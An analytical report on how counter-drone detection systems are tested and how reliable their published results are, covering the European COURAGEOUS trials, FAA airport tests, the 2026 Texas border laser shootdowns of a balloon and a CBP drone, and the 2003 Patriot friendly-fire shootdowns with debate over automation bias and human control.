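The detection measures cover the range, the delay and the error in position. The tracking measures show how well the system follows the drone after detecting it. Suppose a drone spends 100 seconds in the area and the system follows it with three separate tracks of 30 seconds each. Track completeness is then 90 percent, but the longest unbroken segment covers only 30 percent of the flight. A crew that sees three short tracks may also believe that three drones came.

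For identification, the method uses the detection rate and precision explained earlier, but it counts time instead of objects. It measures hits by the time a real drone had a track that the system had correctly identified, misses by the time the drone had no such track, and false alarms by the time the system reported a drone where there was none. Ten false alarms of ten seconds each therefore count the same as one lasting 100 seconds, although the crew would have to respond ten times. None of the method's measures counts false alarms per hour.

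De Cubber and colleagues define the false alarm rate in words as the share of alarms that are false. But their formula divides false alarms by the sum of false alarms and correct rejections, which gives the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm. For the earlier example of 1,000 birds and one drone, the definition in words gives 98 percent and the formula gives 4 percent. A supplier could quote the lower figure and still follow the published formula.

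Analysts convert each measure to a score between 0 and 1, based on what the scenario requires, and the buyer decides how much weight each score gets. A prison might care most about locating the pilot, and an airport about early warning. Two buyers could therefore rank the same two systems differently, so an overall score means little without its weights.

### What the European trials published

Between March 2023 and April 2024, the project tested the method at Athens airport, the Lombardsijde military base on the Belgian coast and the ATLAS test center in Spain. The drones were both commercial and homebuilt. Besides programmed routes, police units flew unannounced free flights to imitate an erratic pilot, which made the test harder than Oslo's.

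Mohamoud and colleagues processed the output of more than 20 systems from two of the trials and scored each system on individual functions and overall. They did not publish the scores because of an agreement with the manufacturers. Borghgraef, Vandewal and De Cubber (2024) explain in *COURAGEOUS* that they used the results of the Belgian trial, which simulated a maritime border, to evaluate the method and did not rank the systems.

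The published result shows that the method can turn field data into scores. De Cubber and colleagues also say it can tell better systems from worse ones in varied conditions. That is plausible, since the calculation is explicit and uses the drone's true path, but outsiders can't check the claim without the data.

### Airport tests in the United States

The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has tested detection systems at airports for about a decade. 50SkyShades' *FAA reveals UAS detection program* describes an early trial at Atlantic City in 2016 with a system from the contractor CACI. The trial consisted of 141 operations over five days, 69 with a drone in the air and 72 with it on the ground.

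In July 2018 the agency wrote to American airports advising them not to acquire counter-drone systems, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2018). Its tests had produced many false sightings, and heavy radio traffic around airports had hidden some drones' signals. Radars had failed to detect hovering drones, as one would expect from sensors that rely on the Doppler shift.

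FAA's *Airport Safety and Airspace Hazard Mitigation and Enforcement (Section 383)* describes a larger program that Congress then required. Researchers planned to test at least ten technologies between February 2022 and September 2023. FAA (2024) confirms that testing took place at all five airports: Atlantic City, Syracuse, Huntsville, Seattle-Tacoma and Rickenbacker in Ohio.

Defense Daily's *FAA Drone Detection And Mitigation Testing Shows Mixed Results* reports that 62 percent of the detection technologies and 33 percent of the mitigation technologies, such as jammers, completed the FAA's testing program. These percentages don't measure performance, which officials were still analyzing when they released them. A system that finished could still have missed many drones or raised constant false alarms.

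More recent trials have been larger, but they have added little to the public record. In April 2025 the FAA flew more than 100 commercial drones and several large ones over two weeks at Cape May, New Jersey, according to its announcement (FAA 2025). The flights took place over water, in daylight and on weekdays. Sensors and Systems reported that findings would become public after analysis. In July 2026 the Transportation Security Administration led counter-drone tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. *TSA cUAS Testing Support* (FAA 2026) describes how FAA staff observed the procedures and measured each mitigation system's radio emissions.

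AAAE's *FAA Releases UAS Detection and Mitigation ARC Report* reports that an FAA advisory committee has recommended minimum performance standards, a regularly updated list of approved technologies, and protocols for testing at airports. Airports would then not have to run their own trials to find out whether a product works.

### How the field results compare with laboratory scores

Laboratory classifiers typically distinguish birds from drones with about 90 percent accuracy or more. But the radar that the Department of Homeland Security tested outdoors correctly classified the test drone at only 15 percent of opportunities.

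The Oslo systems detected nearly every drone, but their radars raised nearly eight times as many false alarms an hour as Ahmad and colleagues' experimental classifier did on recordings from live trials, even though the Oslo drone was large and suppliers had chosen where to put their sensors. The comparison is rough, since the sites differed and the Oslo radars are now five years old. Still, it suggests that a laboratory score is a better guide to how often a system will recognize a drone than to how often it will raise a false alarm.

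Police monitoring at Gardermoen also provides a rare estimate of how common real drones are. In July 2021, before the exercise, police detection equipment there recorded 125 unauthorized flights within five kilometers of the airport, or about four a day if the monitoring lasted all month. A combined system with six false alarms an hour would raise about 144 false alarms a day, so even if it caught all four drones, only about 3 percent of its alarms would be real. For radar alone, the share would be under 1 percent. The true rates may be better at night, when there is less traffic, but no plausible correction would make most of the alarms real.

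Such estimates are necessary because trials seldom run long enough to measure precision directly. Each Oslo flight lasted between 4 and 13 minutes, and a drone was in the air for most of that time. This kind of trial can't show how a system performs during a quiet week, when every alarm is false, or on a day of heavy bird migration. The three months of monitoring before the exercise were long enough, but intruding drones carry no GPS loggers, so nobody could establish how many the equipment missed.

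Trials also rarely include the objects that cause the most difficult mistakes. The COURAGEOUS method allows for birds and harmless drones in its scenarios, but the published accounts give no results for them, for balloons, or for friendly drones flying alongside hostile ones.

### How much of the data is secret

Real incidents do little to fill these gaps, because only 5 percent of those reported in the European review involved a working detection system. Manufacturers' descriptions are also thin. De Cubber and colleagues collected information on 260 products but kept only the 144 with sufficiently detailed and suitable data. Of those, 53 percent relied on a single detection technology and so lacked the combination of sensors that kept false alarms down at Oslo.

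Buyers therefore get much of their information from the sellers. Geert De Cubber, who led the COURAGEOUS work, told Janes (2023) that several companies claim to detect 90 or 95 percent of drones, but that without a standard test "these performance claims are worthless". His project has since produced such a test and kept the results confidential.

The two reasons given for this secrecy are not equally strong. De Cubber and colleagues call the data security-sensitive because the systems protect critical infrastructure. An attacker who knew that a certain airport's radar loses hovering drones could exploit that weakness. Mohamoud and colleagues cite their agreement with the participating companies. That agreement protects commercial interests, but it also hides poor products from future customers.

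INTERPOL published every score but identified suppliers only by code names from Norse mythology, such as Balder or Loke. Readers can learn that one system raised 11 false alarms in a single flight, but not which company supplied it. The organizers of the later European trials could likewise have published false alarms per hour for each type of sensor without naming a product or a protected site.

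## The Texas laser incidents of February 2026

Published trials of counter-drone systems rarely include balloons or friendly drones. In February 2026, American crews near the Mexican border fired a laser at what was, by most accounts, a party balloon on February 9, and at a U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) drone on February 25.

Both crews used a version of LOCUST, a 20-kilowatt laser weapon from the American company AeroVironment. The Army's version, the Army Multi-Purpose High Energy Laser (AMP-HEL), had been in the region since at least July 2025, according to Laser Wars, a newsletter on directed-energy weapons. The system locks onto an object, and the beam heats it until some part fails. According to an official cited in *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (Altman and Newdick, 2026), nobody had fired a laser weapon at drones in the continental United States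 before February 2026.

### The shot near Fort Bliss

CBS News reported that the Army lent the laser to CBP and that the military trained CBP personnel to use it. The FAA was still concerned about the danger to aircraft and planned to discuss it with the Pentagon on February 20, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

CBP did not wait for that meeting. The Wikipedia article *2026 Texas and New Mexico airspace closures* summarizes The New York Times's findings. Over several days, a senior FAA lawyer repeatedly warned Pentagon and CBP officials that the FAA would close the airspace unless the uncoordinated laser tests stopped. On February 9, CBP personnel near Fort Bliss, the Army base beside El Paso, fired at an object they took for a Mexican cartel's drone. The Pentagon then told the FAA that the tests would continue.

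Late on February 10, the FAA ordered a ten-day closure of the airspace around El Paso's airport. The order banned flights below 17,999 feet within ten nautical miles, according to Flightradar24's *FAA closes El Paso airspace* (2026). The FAA lifted the ban after 7 hours and 24 minutes. By then, airlines had canceled seven arrivals and seven departures, according to Kim, Finley and colleagues' *Pentagon let CBP use anti-drone laser before FAA closed El Paso airspace* (2026). Medical evacuation flights had to divert to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away, according to NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026).

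### A drone, a balloon or a miss

The Trump administration blamed the closure of El Paso's airspace on a cartel drone. ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026) and NPR soon reported different accounts from unnamed officials. Two later articles, Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) and DefenseScoop's *Inside a ‘first of its kind’ counter-drone laser test* (2026), differ on whether the laser hit anything.

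| Published in 2026 | Who gave the account | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 11 | Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy | The FAA and the military stopped a cartel drone incursion and "neutralized" the threat |
| February 11 | Two unnamed sources, to ABC News | Homeland Security personnel shot down an object, which one source called a balloon |
| February 12 | An unnamed official, to NPR | CBP shot down a suspected cartel drone, which now appeared to be a Mylar party balloon |
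| February 27 | Associated Press | The laser "did not hit a target" |
| March | DefenseScoop | CBP shot down an object, later reported to be Mylar balloons |

Duffy's version doesn't fit the order of events well. If the crew had removed the threat on February 9, the FAA had no reason to ground airliners the following night, let alone for ten days. Drones are also routine near the border. Officials told Congress they had detected more than 27,000 within 500 meters of it in the last six months of 2024, or about 150 a day, and none of those had shut El Paso's airport. A cartel drone may well have crossed the border that week, but the dispute over the laser explains the closure much better. The closure's intended length also points to the dispute, since the ten days would have ended just after the planned meeting.

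The balloon account is more plausible because the officials who gave it had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed their own government. However, it relies on unnamed sources, and the officials who spoke to different outlets may have been the same people. The Associated Press reported, without giving a source, that the laser hit no target, which could mean that the beam missed or only that the crew hit no real drone. Reporters also disagree on whether there was one balloon or a cluster.

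The government could settle these points by releasing the laser's video, but it disclosed little. On February 11, the Pentagon told reporters it had nothing to add to a statement that largely matched Duffy's. In June, a New Mexico congressman was still pressing for an official report, according to *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport* (Lopez, 2026).

### The drone near Fort Hancock

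On February 25, troops used a LOCUST to shoot down a small drone near Fort Hancock, a border community about 50 miles southeast of El Paso. The drone belonged to CBP, which had not told Joint Task Force–Southern Border, the military command that runs operations there, about the flight.

The shootdown became public only after the FAA closed nearby airspace late the next day, according to CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas*. The FAA expanded an existing restriction over the area and kept it in place until June 24. Commercial flights continued as normal, and emergency flights could enter if they first contacted air traffic controllers in Albuquerque.

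The facts of this case are much less contested. Officials formally notified members of Congress, and others confirmed to Altman and Newdick that the drone was CBP's. A joint statement by the Pentagon, CBP and the FAA described "a seemingly threatening unmanned aerial system operating within military airspace" but did not mention its owner or explain why it seemed threatening.

The military also had an earlier warning. Laser Wars' *The US Military's First Confirmed Laser Kill* points out that The New York Times had reported that the laser had "been taken out of commission" after the balloon incident. The military either brought it back into service within about two weeks or was using another of the same type.

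### Which checks would have stopped each shot

The CBP crew near Fort Bliss misclassified a balloon as a drone. The troops near Fort Hancock correctly classified their target as a drone but misidentified it as hostile.

A balloon can be hard to distinguish from a drone by radar. Mylar party balloons have a thin metal coating, so a balloon that weighs a few grams can return a strong echo. The lack of a rotor signal may not distinguish it from a drone, because the Birmingham experiments showed that a small drone's rotors can also be invisible to radar. A classifier trained only on birds and drones has no correct label for a balloon.

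Other evidence is more useful for telling a balloon from a drone. The Border Patrol, which is part of CBP, uses radars, radio-frequency sensors and infrared cameras to find drones, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). A balloon transmits nothing, whereas most cartel drones near the border watch American agents and would normally send pictures back. A free balloon also moves with the wind, while a steered drone usually turns or flies against it eventually, so software could compare the object's track with the wind at that height. A camera could identify the object at close range, but nobody has published how far away it was or what the crew saw on the screen.

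These checks could become a rule requiring the crew to have at least one positive sign of a drone, such as a radio link, a rotor signature or powered movement, before firing. The rule would probably have saved the balloon. It would also let a few silent, drifting drones escape, which would be a serious problem at a base under attack but a minor one at this border. Cartels have not used armed drones inside the United States, according to an expert in CBS News' *U.S. military uses laser to shoot down 3 cartel drones* (2026). The CBP crew would therefore have risked little by watching an unknown object for a few more minutes.

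The drone near Fort Hancock would have passed all of these tests because it was a drone, so better classification could not have helped. A radio receiver might have helped by locating the pilot, since a pilot standing beside a CBP vehicle would have strongly suggested that the drone belonged to CBP. The simplest remedy was for CBP to announce its flight or for the troops to call CBP before firing.

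Requiring troops to call before firing is safer than relying on announcements of friendly flights, because a call still works when someone forgets the announcement. If troops treat every unannounced drone as hostile, one missed message is enough to make a friendly drone a target. Troops also have time to call when a drone is only observing the border, which they would not have if an attack drone were seconds from a barracks.

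Lawmakers from both parties blamed poor coordination. They were right about the Fort Hancock drone but only partly right about the balloon. Coordination with the FAA would have protected airliners and avoided the sudden closure, but air traffic controllers do not track party balloons and could not have identified the object for the crew.

In *Can a Laser Weapon Operate Safely in Civilian Airspace?* (AeroVironment, 2026), published the month after the incidents, company engineer Aaron Westman describes an operator who presses a button for every shot. If the crews used the weapon that way, there was a human in the loop both times, and the problem was not that a machine acted without a person. A second person approving the shot would have helped only if that person knew something the operator did not.

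### What the White Sands test measured

The two incidents led the government to speed up a safety test of AMP-HEL. JIATF 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, carried it out with the FAA and about half a dozen other agencies on March 7 and 8 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. According to DroneXL (2026), the FAA wanted evidence on what the beam does to aircraft materials and whether the laser reliably shuts itself off when a friendly aircraft enters its tracking cone.

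To test the materials, the team placed a Boeing 767 fuselage on the range and fired at it for up to eight seconds from the laser's maximum effective range. The task force reported no structural damage. Westman says a distant airliner should also be safe because the beam is narrowest at a chosen distance, and its intensity falls about tenfold within a few hundred meters past that point.

The test result is reassuring for an airliner far behind a drone. But a beam focused at long range makes a larger, weaker spot than one focused close by, so the result is weak evidence for the safety of an aircraft much nearer to the laser. Colonel Scott McLellan, the task force's deputy director, told DefenseScoop that the team fired from various distances, but the task force published a result only for the longest. Structural damage is also only one kind of harm. DefenseScoop could not establish whether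 the test covered all the systems that make an airliner work, and the published summary does not mention pilots' eyesight.

The shutoff relies on ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast), a radio signal that airliners and many other aircraft use to continually report their position. If the laser detects such an aircraft near its line of aim, it stops, even while tracking a suspected enemy drone. The team demonstrated this on the second day by flying several aircraft behind simulated targets.

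The most persuasive demonstration was unplanned. The laser shut down while tracking a target without firing, and the testers did not at first know why. They traced the shutdown to an aircraft bound for Albuquerque, which was far beyond the beam's reach but within about one degree of the line of aim. McLellan called this the "tipping point" of the evaluation.

The shutoff errs on the side of caution, as the FAA wanted. But in a real attack, the crew would have lost the use of its weapon because of an aircraft the weapon could not have harmed, and would not have known why. Such interruptions could be common near a busy airport, and an operator who sees many needless shutdowns may start looking for ways around them.

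AeroVironment describes several other automatic checks before each shot:

- The laser points away from protected "keep-out" zones.
- Its internal subsystems are working within safe limits.
- It has a proper lock on a target.
- The safety interlock switches are engaged.
- The software's own safety checks are satisfied.

A single failed check blocks the shot. The command system, which combines radar, aircraft transponders and other sensors, can also block it when protected aircraft are nearby. All of these checks cover where the laser is pointing and whether it is working properly, not whether the target is a balloon or whose drone it is. A balloon that the laser is tracking steadily meets the lock requirement, just as a drone would.

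The shutoff would probably not have prevented either incident, because party balloons and most small drones do not broadcast ADS-B. The command system might have saved the CBP drone, but only if someone had entered it as a friendly aircraft, which would have required the notice that CBP failed to give.

Published accounts of White Sands do not describe any test of identification. McLellan mentioned scenarios with "threat", "friendly" and "unknown" aircraft, in which the system kept the operator from firing, but DefenseScoop attributes the shutoff to ADS-B signals, which separate aircraft that transmit from those that don't. The government has not released the full results, so it may have tested more than officials described. AeroVironment's record of more than a thousand safe engagements with drone targets in four years is not evidence of reliable identification either, because on a test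 range the crew already knows that the target is a drone and who launched it.

### The April agreement

On April 10 the FAA (2026) announced that it and the Pentagon had completed a safety assessment and signed an agreement. They concluded that the laser does not pose "undue risk to passenger aircraft" and promised to keep coordinating its use. The announcement does not mention how crews identify targets.

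The agreement is not public, and a JIATF 401 spokesperson declined to provide it to DefenseScoop. The outlet's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026) reports that the agreement's framework will apply to any counter-drone system used in the United States.

The agreement settled the dispute that had closed El Paso's airspace. If its published summary is complete, however, crews would be just as likely to shoot at the wrong target, such as another balloon, though the mistake would be less dangerous to everyone else.

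### The shootdowns since August

Troops used the laser again on August 25 and 26, shooting down three drones in the Rio Grande Valley, at the southern end of the Texas border. Laser Wars found no sign of a major airspace closure this time. Joint Task Force – Southern Border (2026) called the drones hostile because of their "use in direct support of activities posing a physical threat" to American troops and CBP personnel. Its commander said cartels use drones to smuggle people and spy on American forces.

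By early September the count had reached 11 drones in ten days. Military officials also reported that suspected drone activity in the valley had fallen by about 75 percent, according to AVweb's *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%*. They acknowledged that drone operators might have moved to other routes.

The 75 percent figure is hard to evaluate because the military has not said what it is measured against. Colonel Robert Felicio, whose brigade operates in the valley, declined to give CBS News the daily counts from before or after August 25, according to MiGFlug's *AMP-HEL* (2026), an article on an aviation site. The article also cites 2023 Border Patrol testimony that the valley had more than 10,000 incursions a year. At that rate, about 270 would be expected in ten days, and the 11 destroyed drones would equal about 4 percent of that number. Removing them may have had a larger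 effect, because one drone can make many flights, and soldiers saw the same one pass an overlook three times. Even so, most of a 75 percent fall would have to come from operators who stopped flying or went elsewhere.

There is also little public evidence of what the 11 objects were. The task force's announcement of the first three omits their models and the exact location. When CBS News asked whether they had been in American or Mexican airspace, Northern Command, which oversees the task force, cited operational security. Lopez (2026), in the Pentagon news service article *Army lasers blast drones, proving directed-energy weapons are future*, writes only that the drones "were believed to be linked to drug cartels". In September, The Next Web's *The US Army used a laser weapon on American soil* noted that nobody had publicly confirmed who flew them.

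The best outside evidence comes from Mexico's Defense Ministry. It described the three as commercial-style drones that migrant smugglers used to watch the authorities, and said they were over American territory, according to Texas Public Radio's *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border* (2026). The ministry did not explain how it knew, and it cooperates with the American forces at the border. Still, a second government agreed that the objects were drones used by smugglers. There is no comparable account for the other eight.

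Neither government claimed that the three drones carried weapons. The drones counted as hostile because the people flying them were helping smugglers avoid patrols. A crew cannot see that in a radar echo or a camera image, and has to infer it from where a drone flies, how often it returns and what happens on the ground below. A single pass is too short for this, but crews can observe for longer when the same drones come back night after night.

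Troops had time to be selective. CBP detected more than 42,000 drone flights near the border in fiscal year 2025, though it cautioned that not all were necessarily malicious, according to AeroVironment. The military stopped about 300 drones between January and early September 2026, mostly by jamming. If flights continued at the 2025 pace, it stopped about one in a hundred. A crew that acts on so few tracks can choose the clearest cases, so its shots may be well chosen even if its detection system raises many false alarms. Taer's *How The U.S. Is Using A Laser Weapon* reports that soldiers aim the laser with a game controller while watching camera footage on a tablet, so video of each engagement may well exist. A burned drone also leaves wreckage. Publishing the drone models and a few of the images would answer most of the open questions without revealing much about the defense.

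Gallegos (2026), in *El Paso drone operators impacted by new FAA drone restrictions*, reports that in October 2026 the government restricted drone flights below 400 feet within 1.15 miles of the border on the American side. If hobbyists comply, a drone that crews see in that strip is more likely to belong to a smuggler, though it may belong to another government agency. Crews will then have more reason to assume that an unannounced drone is a smuggler's, so a missed message like the one at Fort Hancock becomes more dangerous.

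## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the Patriot, the U.S. Army's main air and missile defense system, killed three airmen in two mistaken shootdowns. The crews believed they had a minute or less to decide whether to fire, whereas the laser crews in Texas could have watched their targets for several more minutes at little risk.

### Automatic and semi-automatic control

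A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station, where two soldiers sit at screens. The computer tracks each object, classifies it by its speed, height and path, and displays a symbol for that class. The soldiers can send an IFF challenge, check the flight data and consult the battalion's command post.

In semi-automatic mode, with a human "in the loop," the computer ranks the threats, but the system fires only if an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, with a human "on the loop," the system fires at any track that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it.

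John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Safeguard was an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower airspace, where friendly aircraft also fly, so the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to take part in every step. By 2002, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

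Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 2003, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to one. The board concluded that a largely automatic system suited to heavy missile attacks was a poor match for these conditions.

### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. on March 23, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an IFF challenge, received no reply and fired. The interceptor killed the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams.

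The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry. The Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement, but the system had labeled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile on weak evidence. Its software identified such missiles partly by flight profile and partly by the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have reflected only the missiles that Iraq was likely to have.

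The board also concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery's encrypted challenge was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributing factor, although the Tornado might not have answered in either mode if its IFF equipment had no power.

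The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their battalion by radio through a neighboring battery. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognize a friendly aircraft with broken IFF.

Accounts of how long the crew had vary widely. The board estimated about a minute. FlightGlobal reported less than a minute, with up to 50 tracks on display, and added that the newly trained crew had intercepted a real missile the day before. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's work on fitting the system to its users, gives less than ten seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army site, gives three minutes from the missile classification to the Tornado's destruction. These figures may measure different intervals, but they affect any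 judgment of the crew, because three minutes might allow a call to another unit and ten seconds would barely allow a glance at the flight data.

If the crew had waited, they would probably not have shot down the Tornado. The board found that the software would likely have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

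### The F-16

The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot damaged the radar with an anti-radiation missile, the kind of weapon the crew in Kuwait had thought was coming at them. Central Command said there were no American casualties, Fox News reported. An unnamed official told AFP that the radar stood some distance from the main battery, according to Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003).

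Much less is known about what this battery's crew saw. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims they had taken cover from mortar fire and left the system on automatic, but gives no source. If so, nobody was supervising the battery when it locked on to the jet.

The pilot may also have mistaken the Patriot for an Iraqi system, as Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, suggested in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Patriot radars had already been locking on to friendly jets regularly, according to a Trench Art article on the clash, which draws on a history of the air war by Benjamin Lambeth. Some pilots came to fear Patriot more than Iraqi missiles. A defense that often threatens friendly aircraft can therefore be attacked by them.

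### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, Patriot units put their launchers on standby. Hawley explains that commanders wanted a second check before any shot, but the batteries remained in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Returning a launcher to "ready" would therefore let it fire without further approval.

Early on April 2, two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier after a mission over central Iraq. One Patriot battery reported a ballistic missile to the battalion command post, which accepted the report. Seconds later, a second battery detected what looked like the same missile heading for its own position. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command found that these reports made the operators "increasingly confident" in the identification.

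The tactical director at the command post told the battery to bring its launchers to ready. Hawley says the director meant only to prepare for a shot and either did not know or had forgotten that the battery was in automatic mode. The system fired two missiles, which killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the jets.

In Hawley's account, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track, and when the interceptors' own seekers found no missile, they locked on to the jet. Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and longtime critic of Patriot, similarly suggested in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) that batteries placed close together had picked up one another's signals. If so, the agreement between batteries was poor evidence of a real missile, because the radars shared the flaw that produced the false track.

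The most detailed account of the screens is in *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation by a Texas television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion. It relies largely on unnamed Army sources, who told Riggs that the display showed a launch point in Iraq, a predicted impact on the battery itself, and a second object labeled unknown. That object may have been White's jet, which would fit Hawley's explanation. The crew could have opened a tab showing whether the supposed missile was moving at the speed of an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked.

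The display at another battery, about 100 miles to the south, then changed the label for White's wingman from "unknown" to a ballistic missile. That crew had more time. Riggs's sources said its officers examined the flight data and held fire despite an order to launch.

The Army had been warned about false missile tracks. Riggs had seen them on the battalion's screens in Kuwait before the invasion, including one that nearly led soldiers to shoot at a Navy jet. An internal Army report described similar tracks in Jordan and acknowledged that nobody had told the units in Kuwait about them. Soldiers had learned to expect false tracks, but Riggs's sources said this one looked unlike any they had seen, so their experience may have made it more convincing.

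Investigators disagreed about how far to blame the crews. The Central Command inquiry found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but its public summary did not specify which ones. The command disciplined nobody. Hawley reports that an Army board had recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the interceptors in flight, a recommendation Hawley considered unwarranted hindsight.

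After White's death, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its approval, even in self-defense. Approval would often have taken too long against a ballistic missile, but no more Iraqi missiles came.

### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory to examine the shootdowns. Of the 11 Patriot engagements by American crews, nine were against missiles and two (18 percent) were against friendly aircraft. Those two amounted to about one wrong shot for every 20,000 coalition sorties. The share of wrong shots was high because real targets were so rare, which is also why most drone alarms are false.

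Vane complained of a "lack of vigilance" among operators and of "unwarranted trust in automation", the latter according to Hawley's article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Hawley's team agreed that crews had trusted the system too much, but traced the problem to decisions that others had made years earlier. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to people, without establishing whether people could handle it. Earlier tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but training and procedures did not reflect this.

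Training emphasized routine drills, and the Army often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had also focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft.

Hawley concludes that an automated system in the hands of a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. The crew may be able to intervene, but they cannot do so well if they do not know when the system is likely to be wrong. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 incidents, a person confirmed a misidentified track in semi-automatic mode. Requiring a person's approval therefore did not ensure an independent check.

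Hawley proposes three main remedies. Crews must accept that the system makes mistakes and learn from experience when to trust it. They need years of practice on difficult cases, with instructors who challenge their decisions. Developers need to test prototypes with users early enough to change the design.

The Army acted on some of this by teaching crews to question the system's labels and adding a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's explicit consent before the system fires. But Hawley found that training did not get much longer and that soldiers still moved on before gaining enough experience. When the Army tested upgraded software a few years after the war, mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft were still frequent. In 2017, Hawley wrote that similar errors continued in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

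Hawley also doubts that training can solve the whole problem. He argues that expecting people to reliably supervise a complex automated system is unreasonable in many respects, because they are poor at staying alert and at rebuilding their understanding of a situation in seconds.

### Did the mistakes begin with the software?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Machine Failing* (2024), places more weight on how the Pentagon buys software. The Pentagon usually sets the requirements at the start, and a contractor then designs, builds and tests the product in sequence. Soldiers try it near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive, so known faults stay in the system and operators must work around them.

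Ding argues that more experienced crews would probably not have greatly reduced the danger in 2003, because they would still have had little time or information to overrule the system. Earlier contact with operators might have led the contractor, Raytheon, to make the missile criteria adjustable for each war. Ding contrasts this with planning software for the 2021 Kabul airlift, whose developers worked closely with users and fixed problems within hours.

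The Tornado shootdown is the best evidence for this argument. The Patriot crew followed their rules, and narrower criteria might have prevented the false label. Ding relies more on Patriot's poor handling of IFF, which fits this case less well because the British board found that the aircraft had a fault and that the battery's encrypted challenge worked.

The F/A-18 shootdown is harder to assign to either explanation. Ding concedes that interference between radars would have been difficult to discover during development. The crew to the south avoided the same error while using the same software, which supports Hawley's emphasis on human judgment, though that crew had more time. But the order to make the launchers ready was dangerous because the system lacked a simple way to require consent in automatic mode. Units had improvised by putting launchers on standby, and Weapon Safe later gave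 them a proper control. If developers had worked with users earlier, they might have provided it before the war.

Hawley's and Ding's arguments overlap considerably, since Hawley also criticizes the Pentagon's development process and Ding draws on his work. They differ mainly on how much a better crew could have done with the system as it was. Researchers could test this by replaying the 2003 tracks in a simulator to novice and expert crews, using both the original displays and ones redesigned with operators. Hawley's case would be stronger if experts using the original displays prevented most of the mistaken shots. Ding's would be stronger if experts did little better than novices on the original displays, but both groups did well on the new ones.

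The later Army tests do not settle the question. Errors persisted after software changes, but the crews were still poorly trained and the Army had not changed its basic approach to development. Ding's cases are also a limited test because they include three accidents and one success but no traditionally developed system that avoided accidents. The Kabul software scheduled flights and did not have to identify an enemy.

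### The comparison with Aegis

The Navy's Aegis system, which defends warships, is partly comparable to Patriot. Both can identify tracks automatically, recommend targets for a person to engage, or fire unless someone stops them. But Kahn and colleagues found that the Navy gives people a larger role. Several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. Navy training material warns that IFF equipment may malfunction, while Patriot crews learned to trust their system.

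Aegis crews have also made fatal mistakes. In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending like an attacking fighter. They were fighting Iranian boats and expected an attack. A section below examines a later Aegis error, covered in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

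Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organization's rules and training can push people toward trusting a machine or toward overruling it, and that both approaches carry risks. Aegis is therefore poor evidence that greater human control is enough to prevent errors. The Navy's approach may still be safer than the Army's, because the ships and Patriot batteries faced different threats and Kahn and colleagues do not compare their error rates.

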